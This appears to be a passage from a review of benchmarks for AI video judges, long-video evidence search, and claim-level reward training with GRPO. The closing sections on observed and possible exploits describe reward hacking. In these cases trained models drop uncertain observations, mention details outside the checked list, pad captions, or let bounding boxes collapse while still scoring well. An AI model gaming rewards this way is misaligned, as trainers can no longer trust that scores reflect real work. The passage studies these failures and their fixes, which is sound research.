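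They also varied how many frames VideoJudge receives when judging, and found little benefit beyond about 120. The software takes one frame per second, so many of the test videos have fewer than 120 frames. The result therefore doesn't show how many frames an hour of video would need. VideoJudge fails on collections that last for hours.

### Harder pairs written by current models

Two larger benchmarks, VideoRewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) and the Video Understanding Reward Bench (Wei and colleagues), use harder questions, and the best judges do only moderately better than guessing on them.

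| | VideoRewardBench (2025) | Video Understanding Reward Bench (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 1,563 | 2,100 |
| Videos | 1,482 | 440 |
| Longest videos | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Videos of a minute or less | 59.9% | 48.6% |
| Videos over five minutes | 6.9% | 15.4% |
| Average answer length | 104 words | 1,143 tokens |
| Best accuracy in the original study | 63.6%, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.8%, VideoDRM |

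For most topics, Zhang and colleagues made the questions harder by removing those that a strong model could answer without the video or that a small video model could answer with it. When a question has a known answer, the better response is the correct one. For open-ended descriptions, human annotators chose the better response. The benchmark also includes safety questions, where the worse response helps with a harmful request.

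A judge can score well overall on such a mixture and still be weak at perception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 63.2% overall, helped by 82.9% on safety, but it scored 48.4% on short questions about what the video shows. Even Gemini-2.5-Pro reached only 55.9% on those questions. They are the part of the benchmark closest to a planted-error test, because the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one.

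Wei and colleagues had five models write out their reasoning and then an answer. They paired responses so that one had a correct final answer and the other an incorrect one. The lengths in each pair differ by less than 25%, so a judge can't rely on picking the longer response. Three annotators removed responses whose reasoning didn't match their final answer. VideoDRM, a pointwise judge trained by Wei and colleagues, came first with 63.8%. It also scored 64.7% on VideoRewardBench, slightly above Gemini-2.5-Pro's earlier result.

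GPT-5.2 came second on the newer benchmark with 62.9%, although it received at most 16 frames per video. Seed1.6-VL-Thinking received up to 240 and scored 62.6%. More frames alone don't make a better judge, but too few can cause mistakes. In one example, GPT-5.2 missed an event that should have decided the comparison and chose the wrong response.

These scores are far below the 91% pairwise accuracy that Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts imply on VidHalLoc. Part of the difference may come from newer models, but a VidHalLoc judge also has to check only one visible detail, while a judge of long reasoning may have to solve the problem itself. Splitting responses into claims could be more useful for long reasoning, because a response of over 1,000 tokens contains many observations and one false observation can lead to the wrong answer. But some of the errors will be in the reasoning, which a judge can't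 check against footage.

### Answer order and tied votes

Answer order had a large effect on the pairwise judges. Wei and colleagues showed each pair to the judge eight times and randomly ordered the answers each time. GPT-5.2 chose one position about 60% of the time, and MiMo-VL, an open-weight model, chose one position about 70% of the time.

Repeating the comparison reduces the effect of order, but the way Wei and colleagues count votes makes the scores hard to compare. A pair counts as right only if the judge picks the better answer in more than half the trials, so ties count as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin in every trial would get 25% of pairs right with two trials and 36% with eight, rather than 50%. GPT-5.2's score rose from 52.8% with two trials to 62.9% with eight, partly because ties became less common. Flex-Judge had the lowest score, 37.3%, which is roughly what guessing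 would get. VideoDRM's one-point lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore not good evidence that VideoDRM is the better judge.

In the main VideoRewardBench test, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the two answers in each pair once, so a judge can't raise its overall score by favouring one position. The order can still decide individual pairs. In a separate test, they took up to nine verdicts per pair, reversed the order in half of them, and used the majority. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.6 points higher with nine verdicts than with one. The gain came from some mixture of cancelling the order effect and averaging out random variation.

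Like other pointwise judges, a claim-checking judge that scores each answer separately avoids the order effect, but it can produce many ties if its scores are coarse. FIFA, for example, gave the true and false answers the same score in 28% of VidHalLoc pairs.

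## Judging when the evidence lies in hours of video

VidHalLoc's videos average 50 seconds, so a judge hardly needs to search them. Islam and Song built PlaylistEval to test judging when search is necessary. Each question is about a collection of about 100 hours of YouTube video, and its answer depends on two separate parts of that collection. The judge gives one verdict on a pair of whole answers, and the retriever searches with the question rather than with claims from the answers. This means the benchmark tests looking up footage but not splitting answers into claims.

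### How PlaylistEval makes its answer pairs

Seven collections, on subjects such as history, drama and daily life, contain 457 videos in total. Gemini-3-Flash wrote each question from two segments of up to 30 minutes in the same collection, along with a correct answer of three to five paragraphs. Answering the question requires both segments. The questions identify people and things only by what surrounds them on screen, so the judge has to find the scene to know what a question is about. One history question links the 7 at the start of a cheque for 75 million Ostmarks to the seven "no" votes on a scoreboard for the Rome Statute.

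Gemini-3-Flash then wrote four worse versions of each answer by changing visual details, such as colours, positions, gestures and on-screen graphics. Each version has more serious errors than the last, so any two of the five answers form a pair in which the better one is known. Other models rejected questions that a model could answer from the transcript or from memory, and sets of answers that a model couldn't rank correctly after watching both segments.

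Finally, Islam and Song kept only pairs that at least one of two fairly weak judges got wrong, which left 630 pairs, 90 from each collection. This selection makes the benchmark especially hard for other weak judges, which may be why several small models score below 50%.

Three people compared the answers in each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their 456 ratings matched the intended preference. Their task was much easier than the judges' because Qwen-3.7-Plus had already gone through both segments and picked out short clips for each part of the question and each sentence of the correct answer. The annotators watched these clips, and the screen highlighted the differences between the two answers. The 93.0% agreement is good evidence that the intended preferences are right, but it isn't a fair target for a judge that has to find the footage.

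### Accuracy with retrieved and evenly spaced frames

Islam and Song tested 17 judges. Each received 128 frames and the sound or transcript of the 30-second clips they came from. With uniform sampling, the frames were spread over the whole collection, about 47 minutes apart. With retrieval, an embedding model ranked all the clips by similarity to the question, and the judge received two frames from each of the top 64. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of eight judges.

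| Judge | Retrieved frames | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.7% | 49.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8% | 49.0% |

Retrieval helped all 14 general-purpose models, by between 0.5 and 10.5 points. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had done no better than chance with uniform sampling, gained the most. With 630 pairs, each score has a margin of error of at least three points, so the order of the top few judges is uncertain.

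The three models trained specifically as judges stayed close to 50%, and retrieval didn't help them. VideoJudge had done far better on short videos. Its training may not be the main reason for its low scores here, because the two VideoJudge models have only three and seven billion parameters, and the smaller general-purpose models also scored only 44% to 57%.

Even the best judges were less consistent than their scores suggest. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 75.4% with the answers in one order and 76.7% with them reversed, but it judged only 65.2% of pairs correctly in both orders.

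The newest of these judges date from August 2026, so later models may do better. A model's ability to answer questions about long videos may help predict its accuracy as a judge. Seven of the judges had published scores on LVBench, the set of questions about hour-long videos used to test Deep Video Discovery, and these scores correlated at 0.96 with their accuracy on PlaylistEval.

### High scores with almost no relevant frames

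The scores with uniform sampling are surprisingly high. The evidence cited in each correct answer covers at most 15 minutes of video. If frames are 47 minutes apart, the chance that one falls within that evidence is at most about a third. A judge that was always right when it had such a frame, and guessed when it didn't, would score at most about 66%. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 71.0%, even though a single frame from 15 minutes of evidence will often not show the deciding detail.

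The judges must therefore be getting information from somewhere else. Other videos in a playlist may show the same people and places. The wording of the answers may also reveal which answer is better in some pairs. To guard against this, two models tried to rank each set of five answers without the video. A set failed the check only if both models got the entire order right, so it could pass even if a model could usually tell which of two answers was better.

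Running the judges without any video would show how much the wording contributes to their scores. Until that is done, the 4.4 points that Gemini-3.7-Flash gained from retrieval are a better measure of the value of finding footage than its overall score of 75.4%.

### Giving the judge the right hour

Islam and Song also tested three judges with oracle evidence, which means frames from only the two segments used to write the question. These segments last about an hour in total, so the judges don't have to search the other 99 hours, but the deciding moment may still take up only a few seconds of that hour.

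With retrieved frames, Qwen-3.7-Flash scored 73.6% in this condition, compared with 67.5% when the retriever searched the whole collection. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 63.9% compared with 59.5%, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 62.9% compared with 59.7%.

Within the right hour, Gemma did as well with uniform sampling as with the retriever. An hour contains only 120 clips of 30 seconds, and the retriever selects 64 of them, so it leaves out less than half the video. To be worth using on a single hour-long video, a retriever would probably have to choose far fewer clips and take more frames from each.

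In another test, the judge fetched its own evidence from the right hour. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 65.9% with Google's agentic video mode and 63.9% with a fixed set of frames. The difference is about 13 pairs out of 630, which could be chance. The model was also one of the weaker hosted ones and gave a single verdict on whole answers, so the test provides little evidence about judges that search separately for each claim.

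The same model also gained little from higher image resolution (at most 1.3 points) or from raising the reasoning setting from low to high (0.5 points).

The 100 failures that Islam and Song examined, all by their four strongest judges, had these causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the deciding footage | About 61% | The retriever never returned the segment with the Rome Statute scoreboard |
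| The search found the right clip, but the sampled frames missed the moment | About 15% | No frame showed the on-screen label "spiny dogfish" |
| The judge had the evidence but reasoned badly | About 16% | All four judges preferred an answer that invented a child and a purple flowering plant |
| The judge misread the deciding frame | About 6% | Three judges got the reading on a meat thermometer wrong |

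The other 2% or so were mistakes in the benchmark's own ratings.

Perfect search might fix fewer than 61% of failures, because each failure is counted under the first step that went wrong, and a judge that never received the deciding footage might have misread it anyway. Qwen-3.7-Flash got 32.5% of pairs wrong when searching the whole collection. Fixing 61% of those errors would raise its accuracy by about 20 points, but giving it the right hour of video raised it by only 6.1. The comparison is rough, because Qwen-3.7-Flash wasn't one of the four judges examined and it still had to find the right moment within the hour.

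### How often search finds the right footage

Islam and Song also tested the retriever on its own. For each of 343 questions, it ranked every segment in the collection, an average of 288. Both needed segments were in the top ten for 37.9% of questions, and at least one was for 79.0%. Random ranking would achieve 0.11% and 6.8%. Individually, the two segments were in the top ten for 57% and 60% of questions, close to the 60% search success assumed in the earlier error model. But a segment can last 30 minutes, so the judge may still miss the deciding clip even when its segment ranks highly.

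The retriever did best when its index combined frames and transcripts. With only frames or only transcripts, it found both segments for 30% to 33% of questions.

Finding the exact moment is harder. *Re-thinking Temporal Search for Long-Form Video Understanding* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LV-Haystack, in which people marked the frames needed to answer each question, usually one or two. A frame selected by a method counts as correct if it is within five seconds of a marked one. Recall is the share of marked frames that the method finds, and precision is the share of its selected frames that are correct.

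The search method T* first has a vision-language model list objects to look for. For the question "What did I put in the black dustbin?", the list includes the dustbin and things likely to be near it. An object detector then looks for these objects in a sample of frames. T* samples more frames around the times where the detector finds something, and repeats the search until it has found the main objects or used up its budget.

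In *TimeSearch-R*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search video. The model alternates between reasoning and requesting frames by time range and text query. Training rewards a correct answer, and gives an extra reward if the model can answer correctly again using only the frames it found. The extra reward discourages guessing after a poor search.

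The table gives results for 342 questions about videos averaging 14 minutes.

| Method | Frames selected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 8 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| T* | 8 | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| TimeSearch-R | 8.8 on average | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Uniform sampling | 32 | 24.9% | 1.4% |
| Simpler retrieval method | 32 | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| T* | 32 | 28.2% | 1.7% |

With 32 frames, T* found slightly more of the marked frames than uniform sampling did, and the simpler retrieval method found fewer. T* had a clearer advantage on videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, where its recall was 26.3%, compared with 14.8% for uniform sampling. With about nine frames, TimeSearch-R found nearly as many of the marked frames as uniform sampling did with 32, but it missed more than three quarters of them.

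Better search also improved answers modestly. On long videos from the same source, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.5% with 32 evenly spaced frames to 53.1% with 32 frames chosen by T*.

*LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) shows a much larger effect. Its 3,000 questions each need two to four clips from one video, and the videos average 26 minutes. GPT-5 answered 42.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search for the clips, and 100% when it was given them. Its accuracy with search was about 46% for questions that need two clips, 39% for three and 32% for four.

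These results exaggerate how much of the problem is search, because the agents read written captions of the clips instead of watching them. The questions also came from captions, so an agent that has the right captions only has to understand text. PlaylistEval's judges gained far less from oracle evidence because they still had to handle an hour of footage and interpret the frames themselves.

### Correct answers without the evidence

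TimeSearch-R answered 52% of the LV-Haystack questions in the table correctly, although it found only 22% of the marked frames. *VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mismatch in agents that answer LVBench questions. Six earlier agents each gave between 50% and 89% of their correct answers without having looked at the annotated evidence, compared with 41% for the paper's own agent.

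Some of these answers may have had more support than the figures suggest. An agent gets credit for finding the evidence only if a stretch it looked at overlaps sufficiently with an annotated stretch:

time in both stretches / time in either stretch ≥ 0.05

If the evidence is a four-second event and the agent inspects a two-minute span that includes all of it, the overlap is 4/120, or 3.3%, so the agent gets no credit. The same evidence may also appear elsewhere in the video.

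A second measure avoids this problem by having a language model read the record of each search and decide whether that record supports the answer. By this measure, 38% to 71% of the earlier agents' correct answers lacked support, compared with 11% for the new agent.

Yu and colleagues had the same problem when writing their questions. They discarded 46% of otherwise sound candidate questions because GPT-5 could still answer them when one of the supposedly necessary clips was missing.

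A judge can likewise prefer the right answer because it sounds more plausible, as with the lemon and the lime. Reporting how many correct verdicts rest on footage the judge found would reveal this weakness.

Qiu and colleagues reduce unsupported answers by splitting the work between two models. A planner searches the video and sends clips to an inspector, which receives only the question and those clips. The inspector decides whether the clips are sufficient, and only it can answer. With the same models and training reward, this split raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.1%. The share of correct answers given without finding the annotated evidence fell from 48.3% to 42.1%. A claim-checking judge can use the same split by giving its verifier only the claim and the clips.

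The inspector can still accept irrelevant footage. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues gave it random 16-second clips from outside the annotated evidence. One inspector, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered for 14.6% of these clips when it should have declined. It answered for 73.5% of clips from the annotated evidence.

Repeated searching makes such mistakes more likely. If an inspector wrongly accepts 14.6% of irrelevant clips, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is 1 − 0.854⁵, or 55%. A judge searching for a bay leaf that the cook never used would run a similar risk each time it checked a clip that nearly matched. The risk could be higher, because a retriever returns clips that resemble the claim, while this test used random clips.

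For two of the earlier agents, the search record supported the answer less often when the search was longer. Harder questions also need longer searches, so length may not be the cause. Even so, a judge that allows many searches should require stronger evidence before it accepts a claim.

### Searching by claim or by question

A claim often contains more detail to search for than the question does. PlaylistEval's questions deliberately leave out names, but an answer can include them. If an answer mentions the Rome Statute, searching for that claim can match the name in a transcript or on a scoreboard. The question also needs footage from two segments, and its single embedding has to resemble both. Claims about each segment can be searched for separately.

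False claims can lead the retriever to the wrong footage, as when a search for a lime finds a fruit bowl. This should matter less in PlaylistEval, because its wrong answers keep much of the correct answer's text, and the shared details can still lead to the right scene.

A bigger difficulty is the number of claims, since the answers average about 240 words. If an answer contained 20 claims, a budget of 128 frames would allow only about six frames per claim. A pairwise judge could save frames by searching only for evidence on the points where the answers differ, as VideoHV-Agent does. PlaylistEval gave its human annotators similar help by providing clips for each sentence and highlighting the differences. The annotators' 93.0% agreement doesn't show that a retriever could supply such clips, because Qwen-3.7-Plus chose the clips from the right two segments.

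Several question-answering systems already use possible answers to guide their searches. *See More, Think Deeper* (2026) drafts an answer, describes what should be visible if the draft is correct, and looks for footage that supports or contradicts it. *REVEAL* (2026) turns most questions into two to four searches, but for questions about what is not true, it runs one search per answer option. *Vgent* (2025) uses a model to decide whether the search needs information from the answer options.

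The closest test of whether this helps is in *Finding the Right Evidence* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In one example, the question is why a boy in a video keeps holding a dachshund. Many clips show him with the dog, but the clip that explains why shows a photograph of his ex-girlfriend with the same dog. A search based only on the question can easily miss that clip.

The PACE system first describes every clip based on the question, without access to the answer options. It then reads the options, lists what would distinguish them, and looks for that evidence. On MMR-V, a set of 1,257 multiple-choice questions that require several pieces of evidence, PACE answered 42.6% correctly, compared with 39.5% for Deep Video Discovery using the same underlying model.

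PACE's accuracy fell to 41.5% without the step that uses the answer options to look for evidence. The drop is about 14 questions, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues also marked the visual evidence needed for 100 of the questions. PACE found 66.9% of it and Deep Video Discovery found 56.2%, but the two systems differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the gain to the answer options alone.

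PACE used the answer options to search its clip descriptions on only about one in nine questions. More often, it used them to decide which frames to inspect. On the 65 questions where it did search the descriptions this way, removing that search tool lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 30.7%, a difference of five questions. The results are weak evidence for using answers in the search, and they concern choosing an option rather than judging a written answer.

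Researchers could use PlaylistEval to test directly whether better search alone makes judges more accurate. They could keep the same judges, clip index and 128 frames, but search separately for each claim on which the two answers differ instead of searching with the question. If the judges became more accurate while still giving one verdict per pair, the gain would come from better search and not from checking claims separately.

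## Training models on claim-level rewards

A judge's errors can misrank answers in a benchmark, and when the judge is used as a reward model, they also change the answers that the trained model later writes. Five recent experiments reward individual claims or pieces of evidence, all using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO turns each answer's reward R into an advantage, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

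If two soup answers earn 0.8 and two earn 0.4, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A verifier that lowers all four rewards by 0.1 leaves the advantages unchanged. But two rewards of 0.61 and two of 0.59 also give advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny scoring error between equally good answers can count as much as a large, real difference. If all four rewards are equal, the group contributes no training signal. Claim-level rewards break many of the ties that a whole-answer verdict leaves, but this helps only if the differences in reward reflect real differences in quality.

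None of the five experiments uses a retriever to find footage for each claim. One shows the verifier frames from the whole video, three use footage from the time the answer cites, and one compares the cited evidence with annotations instead of footage.

### Rewarding captions claim by claim

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to write detailed descriptions of videos. The model writes eight captions per video. To calculate the reward, called CuRe, a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, processes each caption in three steps:

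- It splits the caption into atomic claims and gives each one of ten types, such as action, entity, camera or visible text.
- It labels each claim supported, conflicting or uncertain, using frames from the whole video.
- It matches the supported claims, one to one and within each type, to claims from a reference caption that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote.

CuRe gives no reward for uncertain claims or conflicting ones, so it treats "not found" as unsupported. The verifier gets two frames per second, up to a limit of 128, so the frames are further apart in videos longer than 64 seconds. It is instructed to count a claim as supported if the fact appears at any point in the video. "The cook squeezes a lime" could therefore pass because the cook squeezes one over the fish, even if the caption was describing the soup.

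Let n be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number of those that match the reference, and K the number of claims in the reference. The supported claims that don't match are extras, and each earns half credit:

precision = (M + 0.5 × (S − M)) / n

recall = (M + 0.5E) / (K + 0.5E), where E is the smaller of S − M and K − M

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall − length penalty

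E limits how many extras can count towards recall. The length penalty is zero until the caption has 1.5 times as many claims as the reference, then rises steadily to 0.2 at 2.5 times. CuRe calculates precision and recall for each type, then takes weighted averages. Actions have a weight of 1.8 because captions often describe them too briefly, while types such as lighting have a weight of 0.8.

Suppose the reference lists four actions: the cook fries onions, adds garlic, adds tomatoes and squeezes a lemon into the soup. A caption gets the first three right and correctly adds that the cook stirs the pot and wipes the counter, but it says that the cook squeezes a lime into the soup. Then n = 6, S = 5, M = 3 and K = 4. Precision is 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 3.5/4.5, or 78%. The caption has exactly 1.5 times as many claims as the reference, so it gets no penalty and the reward is 0.70.

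The table compares this reward with a plain version that uses S/n for precision and M/K for recall, keeps the same weights, and has no length penalty.

| Caption | Plain reward | CuRe |
|---|---|---|
| Six claims, including the lime | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus six trivial true actions | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Six claims, with the lemon instead | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only the four actions in the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |

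Adding trivial details to the caption raises the plain reward but lowers CuRe. However, CuRe also scores the lemon caption below one that leaves out the stirring and the wiping, although both captions are entirely true. The reward therefore pushes the captioner towards the details in Gemini's reference. Gao and colleagues intend this because they treat the reference as a guide to which details matter. The drawback is that if Gemini had missed the four seconds with the lemon, a caption that mentioned the lemon would get only half credit for it.

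### How much of the gain comes from splitting captions

Gao and colleagues compared several rewards by training a version of the same model with each one, using the same 8,000 videos. The model had 30 billion parameters, and they had already trained it on 78,144 captions written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. They tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. DREAM-1K compares events extracted from the caption with events extracted from a reference description. VCapsBench has a language model answer questions about the video using only the caption, and reports accuracy, inconsistency (lower is better) and coverage. All figures in the table are percentages.

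| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | DREAM-1K F1 | VCapsBench accuracy | VCapsBench inconsistency | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 | 64.48 | 16.81 | 77.51 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.53 | 38.35 | 37.42 | 65.18 | 15.65 | 77.27 |
| Plain claim precision and recall | 42.03 | 35.99 | 38.78 | 65.08 | 16.59 | 78.03 |
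| CuRe precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 | 66.03 | 15.08 | 77.76 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 | 65.69 | 16.30 | 78.48 |
| Full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 | 67.77 | 13.78 | 78.60 |

Full CuRe beat the whole-caption reward by 3.97 points of F1. Plain claim scoring accounts for only 1.36 of those points, and on VCapsBench it was more inconsistent and slightly less accurate than the whole-caption reward. Splitting captions into claims therefore did little by itself. About two thirds of the gain came from the changes between plain scoring and full CuRe, mainly the half credit for extras and the limit on how many count.

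The length penalty may also have contributed, because Gao and colleagues list it only for the full version. This could help explain the odd result that full CuRe achieved higher precision than training on CuRe precision alone. Chance could also explain it, since they trained each version only once. Full CuRe's recall on DREAM-1K was 2.09 points below the whole-caption reward's, so the captions became more accurate but covered fewer of the reference events.

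It is also unclear whether the comparison with whole-caption judging is fair. Gao and colleagues don't give the whole-caption judge's prompt or say whether it saw the reference caption. If it didn't, CuRe had the advantage of a strong model's description of each video. DREAM-1K may also favour CuRe, because it scores captions by their events, much as CuRe scores them by their claims. VCapsBench is less similar to CuRe's reward, and full CuRe led there on all three measures.

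The trained model also wrote more useful captions than Qwen3-VL-235B, the much larger model that checked them. When Seed 2.0 Pro answered questions from captions alone, it averaged 53.7% across six benchmarks with the trained model's captions and 48.8% with Qwen3-VL-235B's. A model can evidently be a useful verifier without being the better captioner, though Gemini's captions also helped here. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model's captions gave 48.1%, but the 5.6-point gap between the trained and untrained models includes the effects of both the first training stage and CuRe.

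### Rewards for evidence that the answer cites

The other four experiments train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions and cite times in the video as evidence. The checker then doesn't have to search for the evidence, but as with the news reports of Bhosale and colleagues, whoever writes the answer also chooses what the checker sees.

In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model list its observations before it reasons about them. Each observation has a start time, an end time and a description, so no separate step is needed to split the answer into claims. An evaluator looks at the cited clip and estimates the probability P_Y that the clip supports the description and the probability P_N that it doesn't. The observation's score is P_Y / (P_Y + P_N), and the perception reward is roughly the average of these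 scores.

A consistency reward checks whether the list contains enough information to answer the question. A second model gets the question and the list, but not the video, and the reward depends on whether it reaches the same answer. If the only item on the list is that the cook stands at the stove, the second model can't determine which fruit went into the soup.

Pu and colleagues trained the evaluator on about 117,000 examples built from pairs of captions that differ in a small detail. Its accuracy on VideoHallucer, a test of false descriptions, rose from 67.8% to 75.4%. On a second test, the original model gave true descriptions an average score of 54% and false ones 33%. Training widened the gap, to 65% and 36%, but false descriptions still scored more than half as high as true ones.

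Argos, the verifier that Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, checks events in a similar way. A language model extracts each event and its cited times from the answer, and a stronger teacher model gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether that stretch of video matches. Other tools check whether points that the answer marks on single frames fall on the right objects. Argos counts this evidence only if the final answer is correct:

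reward = (answer + evidence + 0.1 × reasoning) / 2.1 if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The reasoning term is the probability that a teacher model assigns to the answer, given the video and the written reasoning. A correct answer with half its evidence passing and a reasoning term of 0.9 earns a reward of 1.59/2.1, or 0.76. A wrong answer earns no reward even if all its evidence passes, so a model can't make up for it by citing accurate but useless footage.

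The Semantic Evidence Reward in *SER* checks a single frame instead of a clip. Each claim names an object, a time and a box around the object. A referee model sees the frame with the box drawn on it, an enlarged crop, the question and the correct answer. It grades how relevant the object is and how well the box fits, from A (1.0) through B (0.82), C (0.55) and D (0.18) to E (0). The claim's score is:

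time weight × relevance × box quality, where time weight = exp(−d²/8)

Here d is the distance in seconds between the cited time and the nearest frame that the model received. Suppose the model cites the lemon at 56:26, the nearest frame is at 56:25, and the referee gives an A for relevance and a C for the box. The score is 0.88 × 1 × 0.55, or 0.49. The time weight only penalises citing a moment that the model never saw. The referee judges whether the moment is the right one in the relevance grade.

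Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EG-VQA*, use no footage in their evidence reward. They compare the cited times and descriptions with annotations that people had checked:

match = (time in both stretches / time in either stretch) × similarity of the descriptions

If the annotation runs from 56:20 to 56:30 and the answer cites 56:24 to 56:34, the two intervals overlap for 6 of the 14 seconds they cover together. Multiplying that fraction by a text similarity of 0.9 gives a match score of 0.39. An algorithm pairs cited evidence with annotated evidence to maximize the total match score, which is used to compute a soft F1 that gives partial credit to near misses. The method adds a second F1 that counts only pairs that meet minimum levels of both time overlap and text similarity. It is strong on timing but probably weak on single details, because "squeezes a lime" and "squeezes a lemon"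 are similar descriptions.

The four rewards also differ in how much the evidence can add. The table gives the largest possible amounts for a typical multiple-choice question, except for Huang and colleagues, where it uses an open question.

| Reward | Evidence checked against | Most for the answer | Most for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Cited clip | 1 | 0.2, plus 0.2 for consistency |
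| Argos | Cited clip or frame | 0.48 | 0.48, only if the answer is correct |
| *SER* | Cited frame | 2 | 0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Checked annotations | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Only Huang and colleagues give evidence more weight than the answer in the reward. Fixed annotations make that safer, because the model can't raise its score by finding claims that a verifier would wrongly accept.

### What rewarding evidence adds

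Huang and colleagues report the clearest gain, on videos averaging about three minutes. With rewards only for format and answers, their model scored 36.2% for accuracy, with half credit for partly correct answers, and 4.2 for evidence, averaged over several threshold settings. Adding the evidence reward raised these scores to 42.7% and 12.3. The model's evidence was still poor compared with that of people, who scored 71.0% for accuracy and 56.3 for evidence on a sample of the questions.

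The evidence reward helped only when it gave partial credit. When it counted only pairs that passed both thresholds, the evidence score was 3.6, no better than without any evidence reward. Early in training, almost no evidence passes, so most answers in a group get the same zero and GRPO has no difference between them to learn from.

In *SER*, the referee's grades mainly improved the boxes. On V-STAR, a benchmark that asks what happens, when and where, the average overlap between the model's boxes and the annotated ones rose from 12.4% to 30.7% in the main setting, while answer accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.6%. The referee doesn't need annotated boxes, but the answer reward uses them where they exist, and about 17,000 of the 56,000 training examples came from tasks that involve locating objects. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works without annotated boxes.

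The trained model also did badly on V-STAR videos longer than a minute. Its answer accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 63.5% on shorter videos, and the overlap between its predicted times and the correct ones was 5.4%, compared with 28.8%. Its bounding boxes were about as good as on shorter videos, so the model could locate objects within a frame but not find the right moment. It receives only 16 frames, and a reward for citing a good frame can't help when none of them is good.

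Tan and colleagues tested their rewards on about 1,500 images, which provides little evidence about the video checks. Adding the evidence term to the answer reward improved results on four of eight benchmarks, made no difference on one and lowered them on three, with no change larger than 1.1 points. In a separate small comparison, they trained one model with Argos and another with rewards for answers alone. The points cited by the second model rapidly became less accurate during training, so a model that cites evidence well at first may not continue to if only its answers are rewarded.

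Pu and colleagues' full method raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 38.8 to 45.1, but that gain includes the effect of new training examples and several rewards. Adding the perception reward without the consistency reward didn't directly improve benchmark scores, though the model presented evidence more cautiously.

### Exploits that researchers have observed

That caution was partly a way of exploiting the reward. With a simple average, one safe observation that scores 0.95 beats four that score 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.76. Pu and colleagues found that the number of observations fell during training, as the model learned to offer only those it was sure of. Their remedy changes the number that divides the total:

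perception reward = sum of scores / the larger of n and 0.6 + 0.8n

Here n is the number of observations. The divisor for one observation is 1.4, so the single safe observation earns 0.68, less than the list of four. With this change, the number of observations stopped falling and the model produced more evidence. But for three or more observations the divisor equals n, so the model can still gain by dropping the weakest of the four, leaving three that average 0.82.

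The perception reward counts for at most 0.2 of the total, but GRPO can magnify even a small gain. If every answer in a group is correct and the other rewards are equal, the perception reward alone determines which answers become more likely.

The model could also avoid checks by mentioning visual details outside the list. To measure this, Pu and colleagues had a large model judge whether all the visual information in an answer appeared in the list. A model trained with the perception reward but no consistency reward did worse on this measure than one trained on accuracy alone. Adding the consistency reward nearly eliminated the problem.

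When Gao and colleagues removed the limit on extras in CuRe's recall, the captioner padded its captions with correct but redundant details that weren't in the reference. Even with the limit, extras can raise recall up to a point. Each extra also earns half credit in precision, which pulls precision towards 50% and so raises it for poor captions. Suppose a caption has six claims, of which one matches a four-claim reference, one is a true extra and four are false. Adding six trivial true claims would raise its reward from 0.28 to 0.40 without the length penalty, but the penalty brings it down to 0.20.

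The largest collapse was in *SER*, where doubling the weight of the evidence reward from 0.5 to 1, with the answer weight at 1, cut box overlap from 18.5% to 0.5% but barely changed answer accuracy. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without doing the task. They don't show what the boxes looked like or test other explanations, so reward hacking is only their interpretation. They fixed the collapse by keeping the evidence weight at 0.5 and raising the answer weight to 2, which gave the 30.7% overlap.

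### Exploits that remain possible

The next table lists exploits that these rewards could encourage but that the experiments don't demonstrate.

| Possible exploit | Example from the soup video | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Staying vague | "The cook adds an ingredient" | The consistency reward of Pu and colleagues, since the list no longer reveals the fruit |
| Citing easy footage | A clear shot of the pot on the stove | The relevance grade in *SER*, which gives background objects a D |
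| Citing a very long stretch | The whole video, for one squeeze of lemon | The time overlap in Huang and colleagues |
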